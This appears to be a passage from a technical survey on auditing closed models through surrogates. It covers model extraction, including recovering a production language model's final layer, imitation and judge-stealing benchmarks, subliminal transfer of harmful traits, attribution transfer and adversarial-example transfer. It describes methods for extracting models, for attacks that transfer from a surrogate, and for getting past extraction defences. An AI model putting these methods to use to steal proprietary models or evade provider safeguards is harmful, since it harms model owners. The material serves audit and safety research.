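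Unlabelled data can save many queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues trained one copy using only the target's answers to 250 queries, and it reached a fidelity of 53.6%. A second copy also learned from the remaining photographs, which they had not sent to the target, and reached 88.8%. The second method did better with 250 queries than the first did with 4,000. This is encouraging for auditors, who often have plenty of inputs but few queries, although the result measures average agreement and doesn't show how well the copy matches the target on unusual photographs.

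Using a set of clothing images in ten classes, they then tested what would limit an investigator who had the target's architecture, training data and training procedure. Only the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights, could differ between her copy and the target.

| Inputs | Agreement, different random choices | Agreement, same random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
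| Images altered to fool the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random pixels | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Fixing the random choices still did not produce an identical model, because graphics processors do not always perform calculations in the same way. On ordinary images, the copies matched the target about as well as one could hope, given that the networks were right only about 90% of the time. Agreement was highest on the most typical examples of each class. On unusual images, the copies mispredicted the target's answer in at least a third of cases. An auditor looking for mistreatment of unusual people would therefore be relying on the copy in the cases where it matches the target least well.

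These are small image classifiers, and the recent work on language models discussed below has no comparable table. But the cause is general, since a copy's behaviour depends on chance in training wherever the target's answers don't determine it.

### Exact copies of small networks

Jagielski and colleagues avoided that problem for one class of network by recovering the weights directly. The networks had one hidden layer of units whose output is zero until their weighted input becomes positive and then rises in a straight line. For example, a network with one such unit, f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 4), has an output that is flat up to x = 2 and then climbs with a slope of 6. An investigator who finds the bend and measures the slope knows the whole function. She can't tell whether the two weights are 3 and 2 or 6 and 1, but the outputs are the same either way.

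To copy a network with many units and inputs, an experimenter moves along a straight line through the input space and finds a bend in the network's output for each unit. She recovers each unit's weights by measuring how the slope changes in each direction around its bend, then solves for the last layer as a system of linear equations. For networks with up to 50,000 weights, the copies matched the target on all 10,000 test images, and at 100,000 weights they differed on two. The number of queries rose from about 150,000 for 12,500 weights to about 1.2 million for 100,000. The target also had to return its raw scores to a very high precision.

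Every adversarial image that the researchers designed on their improved copies also fooled the target. An auditor could study almost any flaw on such a copy. But the method relies on assumptions that a target may not satisfy. Jagielski and colleagues also describe networks only 12 units wide that give a non-zero output on only about one input in four billion. Copying these networks exactly can take billions of queries.

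Even proving that two models are the same is hard. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), which copied small networks still more precisely, tried to use the weights of the copy and target to bound the largest difference between their outputs. This failed for some pairs, although their outputs differed by less than a ten-trillionth on all but a billionth of inputs. An exact solver worked only on small networks. The practical alternative was to compare the two models on a billion inputs, which can still miss a rare enough difference.

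### One layer of a production language model

None of these exact methods extends to a large language model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) give several reasons, including that a prompt consists of words, which cannot be changed by a tiny amount to measure a slope, and that the models are far larger and return less precise outputs. They still recovered one part of a model exactly.

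A language model turns a prompt into an internal state, a list of h numbers, and its final layer converts that state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores cannot all vary independently. In a toy model with two internal numbers, a and b, the scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe" might be a, b and a + b, so the third is always the sum of the first two. An investigator who collects a few lists of scores will find that each new list is a weighted sum of the first two lists, and can conclude that h = 2. She can also work out the final layer from these lists, except for how the model arranges its internal numbers.

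With this approach, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and showed that their internal states contain 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the size of gpt-3.5-turbo's internal state and estimated that recovering its full final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the work beforehand and confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make such recovery harder.

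This is an impressive measurement of what queries can reveal. On GPT-2 Small, an open model whose internal state has 768 numbers, the method returned 757, which turned out to be how many the model effectively uses. But an auditor learns very little from it about behaviour. Whether the model refuses a dangerous request depends on how the earlier layers turn that request into an internal state, and the final layer only translates the state into words. Two models could share a final layer even if only one had a backdoor. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still regarded recovering all the weights as impractical for models with billions of them.

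### Copying what a language model writes

An auditor of a language model therefore has to settle for imitation, training an existing open model on the target's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, however, the copies closed little of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered well. The copies reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding training answers.

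The models are much stronger now, but a recent comparison suggests that the starting point still matters most. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six extraction methods on one target, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the surrogate. They scored fidelity by comparing the wording of the two models' answers to 3,000 new prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is roughly the score for unrelated texts. They also varied the number of queries for four of the methods.

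| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (trains on the target's full answers) | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA (also trains the surrogate to prefer the target's answers to its own) | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching (keeps only the extracted final answer) | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS (generates its own follow-up questions) | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

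More queries never produced a noticeably better copy, and three of the methods got worse. At the largest budget, nearly half of the four-word sequences in the SeqKD copy's answers were repeats, compared with 12% at the smallest. This points to a fault in training rather than to 10,000 answers containing less information than 100. Liu and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for each budget. Model Leeching declined for a simpler reason, which is that a surrogate trained on bare answers stops writing full ones.

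SeqKD updates the surrogate once for every 32 answers, so with 100 queries it made only three or four small updates. Its score of 0.343 in the first column is probably close to what the surrogate would have scored without any updates. The surrogate's average accuracy on six standard tests also barely changed with more queries, at 60.7% with 100 and 60.5% with 10,000.

An auditor could not use any of these scores to determine whether a copy had learned a rare behaviour. The test prompts came from the same pool as most of the queries, so none were deliberately unusual, and a few dangerous answers would barely change an average over 3,000 prompts.

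### A relative can agree more than a copy

A second experiment in the same benchmark compares fitted surrogates with stand-in models. Liu and colleagues fitted three surrogates to the target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using 1,000 queries for each. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers then put 508 multiple-choice questions to these models and to several they had not fitted.

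| Model | Fitted to the target? | Same answer as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (the starting point) | No | 27.8% |
| SeqKD copy | Yes | 25.2% |
| SODA copy | Yes | 25.4% |
| QEDKS copy | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |

The instruction-trained model from the target's own family agreed with the target far more often than any copy did. Two of the copies agreed with it slightly less often than the model they were trained from, and less often than a model from an unrelated company. Competence surely explains part of this, because models that pick the right option agree with one another. The questions also test knowledge, and a small model may learn little of it from a thousand mostly conversational queries.

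Before using her budget on fitting, an auditor should check how well the closest available stand-in already predicts the target. If she does fit a model, she should start from that one. Liu and colleagues did not fit Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their results do not show how much fitting would have added to its 70.5%.

The benchmark also covered ten defences, which could hinder an honest auditor. Some change the target's answers to make them less useful for training. One of these cut the fidelity of the QEDKS copy from 0.142 to −0.074 but hardly affected SODA. An auditor who fitted a surrogate to altered answers would be modelling the defence as well as the target. Other defences look for suspicious queries, and two of the three tested flagged every batch of QEDKS's follow-up questions. Like QEDKS, a closed loop generates its queries from earlier answers, so a provider could mistake an audit for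 theft unless the auditor has announced it. Providers' bans on training models with their output are another obstacle.

### Copying a judge

Agreement is easier to interpret when the target returns a score instead of free text. Many developers now use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) copied the judging behaviour of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models. The researchers had GPT-5.4 score 600 answers from 1 to 10, then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter surrogate on the scores. They also converted the scores into comparisons and rankings, so the surrogate could learn to compare and rank answers without further queries.

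| Agreement with GPT-5.4 | 1.7-billion-parameter surrogate | 32-billion-parameter surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same mark | 38% | 50% |
| Within one mark | 59% | 73% |
| Same preference between two answers | 77% | 90% |
| Same ranking of three answers | 63% | 78% |

The copy is much better at ranking answers than at reproducing GPT-5.4's marks. This fits the earlier finding that a surrogate doesn't need to be as good for choosing queries as for estimating a quantity. An auditor could use the larger copy to find pairs of answers on which GPT-5.4's preference looks suspicious, but should not substitute the copy's marks for GPT-5.4's, because they are off by about one mark on average.

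Sun and colleagues chose queries by favouring answers that differed from earlier ones, that the surrogate was unsure about, or that it seemed biased on. Choosing queries this way helped only a little. With random queries, the small surrogate still gave exactly the same mark as the target 37% of the time, though its agreement on preferences fell from 78% to 74% on a second set of questions. The order of training made a much larger difference. When the researchers left out a final stage that mixed marks, comparisons and rankings, exact agreement dropped to 27%.

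Suppose an auditor suspects that the judge gives longer answers half a mark more than they deserve. The small surrogate's marks are off by 1.8 on average, but that alone would not hide the bias, because errors in both directions cancel over many answers. However, the surrogate may have its own bias toward long answers from its original training, and she cannot tell this from the judge's. Sun and colleagues report only average agreement, which does not separate the two. To do so, she would have to send the judge pairs of answers that differ only in length.

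### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A 2025 experiment suggests that a copy can learn more than the target's answers display. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers, then used them to train the student, a second copy of the same original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

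A student model can pick up harmful traits from a teacher model even when it is trained only on numbers the teacher wrote. In one experiment, researchers made a teacher that gave malicious advice, had it write numbers, and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

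A short calculation explains why the base matters. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. Write J(x) for the rate at which the output on input x changes with the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about J(x)Δ, and one small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

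δ = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ,

where η is the step size. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

δ · Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the subject of x. Training the student to write numbers as the teacher does can therefore also give it some of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student had started from different weights, Δ would no longer be the difference between the two models, and the argument would fail. The calculation does not guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait, since it may move towards the teacher in other respects.

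### Choosing the base model

These results favour fitting a surrogate on the target's own base model whenever the auditor can get it. Many commercial products are open models that a company has fine-tuned. If the auditor trains the same open model on the target's ordinary answers, it may pick up a trait that none of those answers displays, and she may then find the trait by questioning the surrogate directly. This would require far fewer queries to the target, although nobody in the work described here used it for an audit. The traits studied were also broad tendencies, and the owl experiment gives no reason to expect a surrogate to inherit a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase.

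Outsiders have no access to the base models behind GPT-5.4 or Claude, so an auditor has to build the surrogate on a different one. The surrogate can learn the behavior shown in the target's answers, but any other trait it displays is at least as likely to come from its own earlier training. The auditor can partly distinguish these sources by asking the surrogate's base model the same questions before fitting. If that base model already gives the troubling answer, the same answer from the surrogate is no evidence that the target gives it too.

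Starting the surrogate from the same open model as the target brings a similar risk. If the company fine-tuned that model to remove a fault, a surrogate trained on too few of the target's answers would still have the fault.

Subliminal learning also makes it riskier with language models to set aside an explanation that appears in only one of several surrogates, a precaution that made sense for digital twins. Suppose an auditor fits surrogates on four open models, one of which happens to be the target's base. A hidden trait might appear only in that surrogate, and she would discard the one correct finding as a quirk. She should send the target a few verification queries before she drops a finding that only one surrogate supports.

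## Transfer measurements: whether findings on a surrogate hold for the target

The extraction experiments mostly measured how often two models agree on an answer. An auditor who uses a surrogate to explain a target's answers also needs the two models to depend on the same parts of the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues measured whether language models do.

The study compared eleven models. The researchers ran five open models themselves: Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They queried the other six through interfaces that return log-probabilities: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models, which they treated as closed. The open models were used as surrogates without being fitted to the closed ones, so the results show only how much models resemble one another without fitting. Whether fitting would make their reasons more similar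 remains an open question.

### Prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity

The most detailed results come from BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. Here, ℓ(x) is a model's log-odds of "true" over "false" on prompt x.

*Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between the log-odds of a surrogate S and a target T over all prompts:

F_pred = corr(ℓ_S(x), ℓ_T(x))².

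To find out what an answer depends on, they removed one part of the prompt at a time, usually a sentence. If x∖i is the prompt without part i, the *attribution* of that part is the change

Δℓᵢ(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x∖i),

which is positive if the part pushed the model towards "true". *Attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between the two models' attributions over every part of every prompt:

F_attr = corr(Δℓᵢ,S(x), Δℓᵢ,T(x))².

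Suppose a prompt asks whether a building's tenants may keep dogs. A surrogate and a target both assign "true" log-odds of 3.0, which is a probability of about 95%.

| Sentence removed | Surrogate's log-odds | Change | Target's log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | | 3.0 | |
| "The lease allows one pet." | −1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "Several neighbours have dogs." | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
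| "Rent is due monthly." | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The two models agree exactly on the answer, but the squared correlation between their changes is only 0.07. The surrogate's answer depends on the lease, while the target's depends on the neighbours' dogs. An auditor who examined only the surrogate would wrongly report that the target applies the lease, and would miss that it gives the right answer for a bad reason.

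On BoolQ, the median prediction fidelity over all 55 pairs of models was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. The drop was just as large between open models, which gave identical results on every run, so random variation in the answers cannot explain it. An auditor therefore has better grounds for saying which sentence a target depends on than which word.

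Some of the agreement between two models' attributions does not depend on what the sentences say. Removing the question, for example, tends to move any model away from the answer it gave. To measure this, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among prompt parts that had the same role and position, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. Fidelity was still 0.175 after shuffling. For sentences from the passage alone, it was 0.017 after shuffling and 0.404 before. For pairs of one open and one closed model, which is the auditor's situation, the unshuffled fidelity was 0.365.

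Each model was run five times to measure how consistent it was across runs. Even the noisiest pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could have scored up to 0.913 if their reasons had been identical, so noise accounts for very little of the shortfall.

Missing data is a bigger problem. The interfaces returned only the 19 most likely next words, so when a model was nearly certain of "true", the list might not include "false". The researchers left such cases out, which removed about a quarter of the prompt parts from the typical comparison with GPT-4.1. When they filled in a low value instead, the median attribution fidelity between open and closed models dropped from 0.404 to 0.165, because the filled-in values implied enormous effects that nobody had measured. Leaving the cases out is more sensible, but the results then provide little evidence about the answers of which a closed model is most certain.

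Results on the other three benchmarks were similar. In ANLI, a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. In WinoGrande, it chooses which of two options fits a blank in a sentence, and in RACE, it answers reading comprehension questions with four choices each.

| Benchmark | Predictions | Attributions | Attention (open models only) |
|---|---|---|---|
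| BoolQ, sentences removed | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 |
| BoolQ, words removed | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 |
| ANLI, three levels of difficulty | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 | 0.948 to 0.950 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 |

ANLI and RACE need a different version of the measure because they have more than two possible answers, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for BoolQ and WinoGrande. Prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons between two models.

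### Agreement on the answer

Part of this gap arises because both models usually pick the right answer. Suppose the correct answer is "true" for half of a set of prompts, and both models average log-odds of +5 on that half and −5 on the other. Each model's log-odds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3, and the two models' variations are unrelated. Prediction fidelity over all the prompts is still 0.54, because the models share the same averages. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for nearly the same prompt, so the shared average cancels out.

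In their November revision, Chlenski and colleagues tested how much this matters by holding the correct answer fixed.

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

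Most of the gap disappears when the answer is fixed, and it reverses on prompts that both models answer correctly. The reversal looks somewhat larger in the last two rows than it is, because dropping the prompts that either model got wrong narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers a correlation.

In an earlier abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Chlenski and colleagues wrote that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates behavioral fidelity". The revised paper is rightly more careful. High prediction fidelity can mostly reflect two competent models getting the same questions right, much as two image classifiers agreed in the extraction experiments. The headline figures therefore do not show that models understand each other's answers well but each other's reasons badly.

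The correction barely changes attribution fidelity, and more than half the variation remains unexplained. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 over the 55 pairs, so pairs that agreed more on answers generally also agreed more on attributions. An auditor could compare a dozen surrogates by their answers alone, using one query to the target per prompt, and measure attributions only for the best.

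### What a surrogate's internals add

An auditor has full access to the surrogate, so she can also examine its attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text. On BoolQ, the open models' average attention agreed at 0.904, much better than their attributions did. Yet one model's attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that similar attention is weak evidence that two models reach their answers in the same way.

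Attention weights are never negative, but a sentence can push an answer either way, so the researchers also looked at the size of the effect alone. For passage sentences, average attention explained about 14% of the variation in size, while how far the surrogate's internal state moved when a sentence was removed explained 42.5%. Internal measurements can therefore give an auditor some idea of which sentences matter to the target, but very little idea of which answer they favour.

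Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, report more positive results for attention. They compared 67 open models on 850 documents and found that each model's attention to the words of a document correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models. In one small Qwen model, the attention a word received correlated at 0.635 with how much a tiny change to that word's internal representation would change the model's predictions of later words.

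Maiorca and colleagues also give a reason for the agreement between models. Under some assumptions about how influence fades with distance, they prove that if two smooth models give nearly the same outputs, and continue to do so when any one word's code changes slightly, each word's share of the total influence must be similar in both models.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A word can strongly influence what comes next in a text without affecting the answer to a particular question, and Maiorca and colleagues measured the size of that influence but not its direction. The theorem also requires the two models' answers to match after small changes to the input, as well as on ordinary prompts. An auditor would have to know that they do, which is close to what she is trying to find out.

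Findings about a surrogate's internals may not hold for the target even if the two models give the same output for every input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model whose output is a weighted sum of its internal numbers φ(x), so that f(x) = w · φ(x). A second model has internal numbers Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the models give the same output for every x, and any input that misleads one misleads the other. But adding the same δ to each model's internal numbers changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which can differ.

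For example, suppose one model stores a pair of numbers as (a, b) and outputs the first, while a second model stores them as (b, a) and outputs the second. Both models output a, but adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first model's output by 1 and has no effect on the second model's. With more stored numbers, the same change is very unlikely to affect both models similarly by chance. If the second model stores a random rotation of the first model's 4,096 numbers, the most effective internal change for one model has an effect on the other that averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.6% of the original effect.

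Suppose an auditor finds that a pattern inside her surrogate represents an applicant's age. She should turn this finding into a prediction about how the target responds to inputs, such as how its answer will change if the application gives a different age, and test that prediction on the target. She should not look for the same pattern inside the target, even if she could.

### Explaining GPT-4o with an open model

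A surrogate with an average fidelity of 0.365 may still explain a closed model well on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues tried to identify these prompts using the surrogate alone. For each BoolQ prompt, they found the passage sentence that most supported the surrogate's answer and measured how much removing it weakened that answer. They call this amount the surrogate's support. They ranked the prompts by support and checked whether the most influential passage sentence was the same for Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o.

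In the third of prompts with the highest support, Qwen's sentence matched GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Chance agreement in that third would be 29%. A simple baseline, which picks the sentence that shares the most content words with the question, matched GPT-4o 63% of the time on the same prompts, so much of the agreement evidently comes from questions that repeat the wording of the passage. Qwen's match rate is still 19 percentage points higher than the baseline's.

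The pattern held for all six closed models, with match rates of 76% to 86% in Qwen's top third and 43% to 53% in the rest. As a surrogate, Llama 3.1-8B did nearly as well as Qwen. Two closed models agreed on 78% of Qwen's top third, so a modest open model was about as useful a surrogate for GPT-4o as another closed model.

Ranking the prompts by the surrogate's confidence did not pick out those with a better match. For Qwen, the typical match was 57% in the most confident third and 61% in the rest. A model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence of the passage.

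Two limits would matter to an auditor. The surrogate answered "true" on between 82% and 86% of the top-third prompts. When Qwen answered "false", the match in the top third was only 53% to 68%. The passage usually states a true answer in a single sentence, whereas a false answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which removing sentences cannot reveal.

The more serious limit is that auditors mostly want to explain a target's mistakes, and a surrogate can help only with mistakes it also makes. When a closed model and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, their most influential sentences matched on 66% to 80% of the top-third prompts. When only the closed model was wrong, they matched on 40% to 49%. An auditor can tell which case applies by comparing the two answers, which takes a single query to the target.

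Removing one part at a time can miss repeated evidence. If two sentences both state that the lease allows dogs, removing either may change nothing, so neither will seem to matter. *Jevidence* (2026) compares scores from this method with evidence that people marked by hand, and finds that the scores identify this evidence only where removing a single marked part changes the model's answer. Some apparent disagreement between a surrogate and a target may therefore come from the method. An auditor who suspects this can remove sentences in pairs, though this requires more queries.

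*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with surrogates, using cheap models to explain expensive ones. Each explanation is a simple formula fitted to a model's answers on 1,000 altered copies of one input. The researchers scored each explanation by how often it predicted the target's answers to altered copies. With GPT-4o as the target, explanations from Qwen 2.5-7B and 14B scored more than 90% as high as explanations from GPT-4o itself.

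One reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues used a surrogate's explanation only where the surrogate gave the same answer as the target. Another is probably the score, which counts correct predictions and ignores how far the log-odds moved. Suppose 85 of 100 altered copies leave the target's answer unchanged. A formula that always predicts "no change" is right 85 times. If an explanation built on the target is right 94 times, the formula gets about 90% of the explanation's score.

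The practical tests are easier to interpret. In one, the researchers added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences fell below 80%. They then removed the examples that an explanation marked as harmful. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with a surrogate's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% when they removed examples at random. The surrogate only had to identify harmful examples, and GPT-4o's accuracy showed whether it had done so correctly.

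### Why misleading inputs transfer between image classifiers

An auditor can also look for inputs that make a surrogate fail, then try them on the target. Researchers have studied this kind of transfer most closely in image classifiers, using images with small adversarial changes. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that an image altered to mislead one classifier is also likely to mislead others. Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that images that make a second model wrong are easy to find, but that the second model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the first.

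Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a change to an input that misleads one model often misleads others because of patterns in the training data. For example, if photographs of cats in a dataset tend to have a faint texture that people do not notice, classifiers of any design trained on them can use it to recognise cats. A small change to the texture can then mislead all the classifiers that use it.

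Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what determines the size of the effect. Let L(x) be the target's loss, which is larger the further its output is from the right answer, and let L̂(x) be the surrogate's. The most damaging small change to the surrogate's input, among changes of length ε, goes in the direction of the surrogate's gradient. If the same change is made to the target's input, the target's loss rises by approximately

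ΔL = ε · ‖∇L‖ · R, where R = (∇L̂ · ∇L) / (‖∇L̂‖ ‖∇L‖).

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

If an image has only two pixels and the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, then with ε = 0.1 the best change for the target would raise its loss by 0.5. If the surrogate's gradient points along (1, 0), the change found on the surrogate raises the target's loss by 0.3, so R is 0.6. Two unrelated gradients would almost never be this close in a real image. For images of 784 pixels, like those in the experiment below, the cosine of two random directions is typically around 0.04.

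The formula separates two influences. The length ‖∇L‖ depends only on the target, and a target that reacts strongly to small changes is easy to mislead with almost any surrogate. R depends on the pair. Demontis and colleagues add a third influence, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input varies when they train the surrogate again on a different sample of data:

V(x) = E[L̂(x)²] − E[L̂(x)]²,

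where E is the average over training samples. When V is large, the search is likely to climb a peak that exists only because of the particular sample, and the target will have no peak there.

One study tested how well inputs designed on a surrogate transfer to a target, using classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The researchers trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without querying the targets. For each of several learning methods, they trained a complex version and a simpler one that had to fit the data more smoothly. Inputs designed on the simpler versions transferred better on average, as did inputs for surrogate-target pairs with better-aligned gradients. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well. Experiments on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

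Transfer can depend heavily on the target. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to mislead on the digits using most of the other models. In one tree, a decision depended on whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the pixel to 0.028 reversed the decision. The forests were much more robust in the malware experiments, which allowed changes to only a few features at a time.

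An auditor without access to the target's gradient cannot compute R, but she can estimate V without querying the target by training her surrogate several times on different samples. A smoother surrogate is not always better, because it may miss a real flaw in the target, such as the hidden penalty in the loan audit.

### What raises the rate of transfer

Later work largely supports the importance of aligned gradients and smoothness. *TRS* (2021) proves a lower bound on the probability that an input misleads both models,

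Pr(transfer) ≥ C − k√(1 − S),

where S measures the similarity of their gradients. For less smooth models, C is smaller and k larger, so the guarantee is weaker. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses a bound of this kind to study the effect of adversarial training. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), adjusting a surrogate to agree better with another model made its loss flatter around the altered images and improved transfer.

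Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared 36 image models and found that inputs designed on adversarially trained models transferred better than those designed on ordinary ones. Adversarial training also produced the digital twins that performed best on synthetic images. An auditor choosing among image models should therefore at least try an adversarially trained one.

The evidence on using several surrogates is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the share of altered images that misled the seven targets rose steadily with the number of surrogates used to create the images. The targets differed in design from the surrogates. Gupta and colleagues, however, found no benefit from using three, five or seven networks instead of one. This may be because their ten networks shared the same design and training data and differed only in the random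 choices made in training. An auditor should probably look for surrogates that differ from one another before adding more.

Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes to transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tries to separate the effects of shared design, similar training data and weaknesses common to all detectors. Published transfer rates are also hard to compare. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard way of evaluating transfer, which may have biased earlier comparisons. Transfer is uneven among language models and models that take both text and images.

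Even when findings transfer at a high rate, an auditor who tests only the surrogate will miss failures that only the target has, such as those caused by a rule that the target's owner added.

### Measuring transfer on a sample

Transfer varies so much between models and between kinds of finding that an auditor has to measure it for her own target. The test should match the claim she wants to make. On 400 of the hardest ANLI questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84. But when Chlenski and colleagues reworded the standing instructions before each question, the shifts in the two models' log-odds were almost unrelated, with a squared correlation of about 0.1. Instructions tuned to improve one model's accuracy lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4% on average. An auditor who had compared only the models' answers would have expected both the effects of rewording and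 the accuracy gains to transfer.

Liu and colleagues offer a model for such a test. Before relying on a stand-in's explanations, they compared them with explanations built on the target for a random sample of inputs. For each input i, they computed

dᵢ = q_stand-in(xᵢ) − 0.9 · q_direct(xᵢ),

where q is the share of the target's answers to altered copies that an explanation predicts correctly. If the direct explanation predicts 95% and the stand-in's predicts 90%, d is 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.045. They accepted the stand-in once a 99% confidence interval for the average of d lay entirely above zero, and stopped after 50 inputs at most. Of the stand-ins that passed, 98.9% really did reach the required level.

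An auditor would need to make two changes to the test. The first is to fix the sample size in advance, which is safer because checking the interval after every input gives a poor surrogate repeated chances to pass by luck. The second is to reduce the number of queries. A direct explanation takes 1,000 queries, so a sample of 50 inputs could take 50,000. Removing one part of the prompt at a time would take about 470 queries for 50 BoolQ prompts, which have eight or nine removable parts on average.

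The auditor can reduce the number of queries further by testing a narrower claim. To show which sentence most influences the target's answer, she has to remove each one in turn. If she only wants to show that the answer depends on the sentence her surrogate picked out, she can send each prompt with and without that sentence, which takes 100 queries for 50 prompts.

She should draw the sample from the inputs her report will cover. If she plans to use the surrogate only on prompts with high support, the sample should contain only such prompts. If the report is about the target's errors, she should sample errors, because Qwen's explanations were least reliable there. If her inputs come from a search, a rate measured on ordinary inputs may be far too optimistic, as it was for digital twins.

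Suppose the surrogate correctly picks the sentence that most influences the target in 41 of 50 prompts. That is an 82% match rate, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence. The auditor should run a simple baseline, such as word overlap, on the same prompts. If the baseline is correct on 40 of them, the surrogate has added almost nothing over the baseline.

The auditor would also have to repeat the test if the provider changed the model. In Chlenski and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from two months earlier.

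If the surrogate fails the test, the auditor should not use it to explain answers she has not checked on the target, though it may still help her choose queries.

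## Controlled audits: surrogates that choose the next query

A surrogate may help an auditor choose the next query even if it cannot explain the target's answers. Hartmann and colleagues measured how many queries a surrogate saves in two audits where they could compute the right answer beforehand. Their method, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), adapts Yan and Zhang's version-space approach to language models.

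### The gap that BAFA measures

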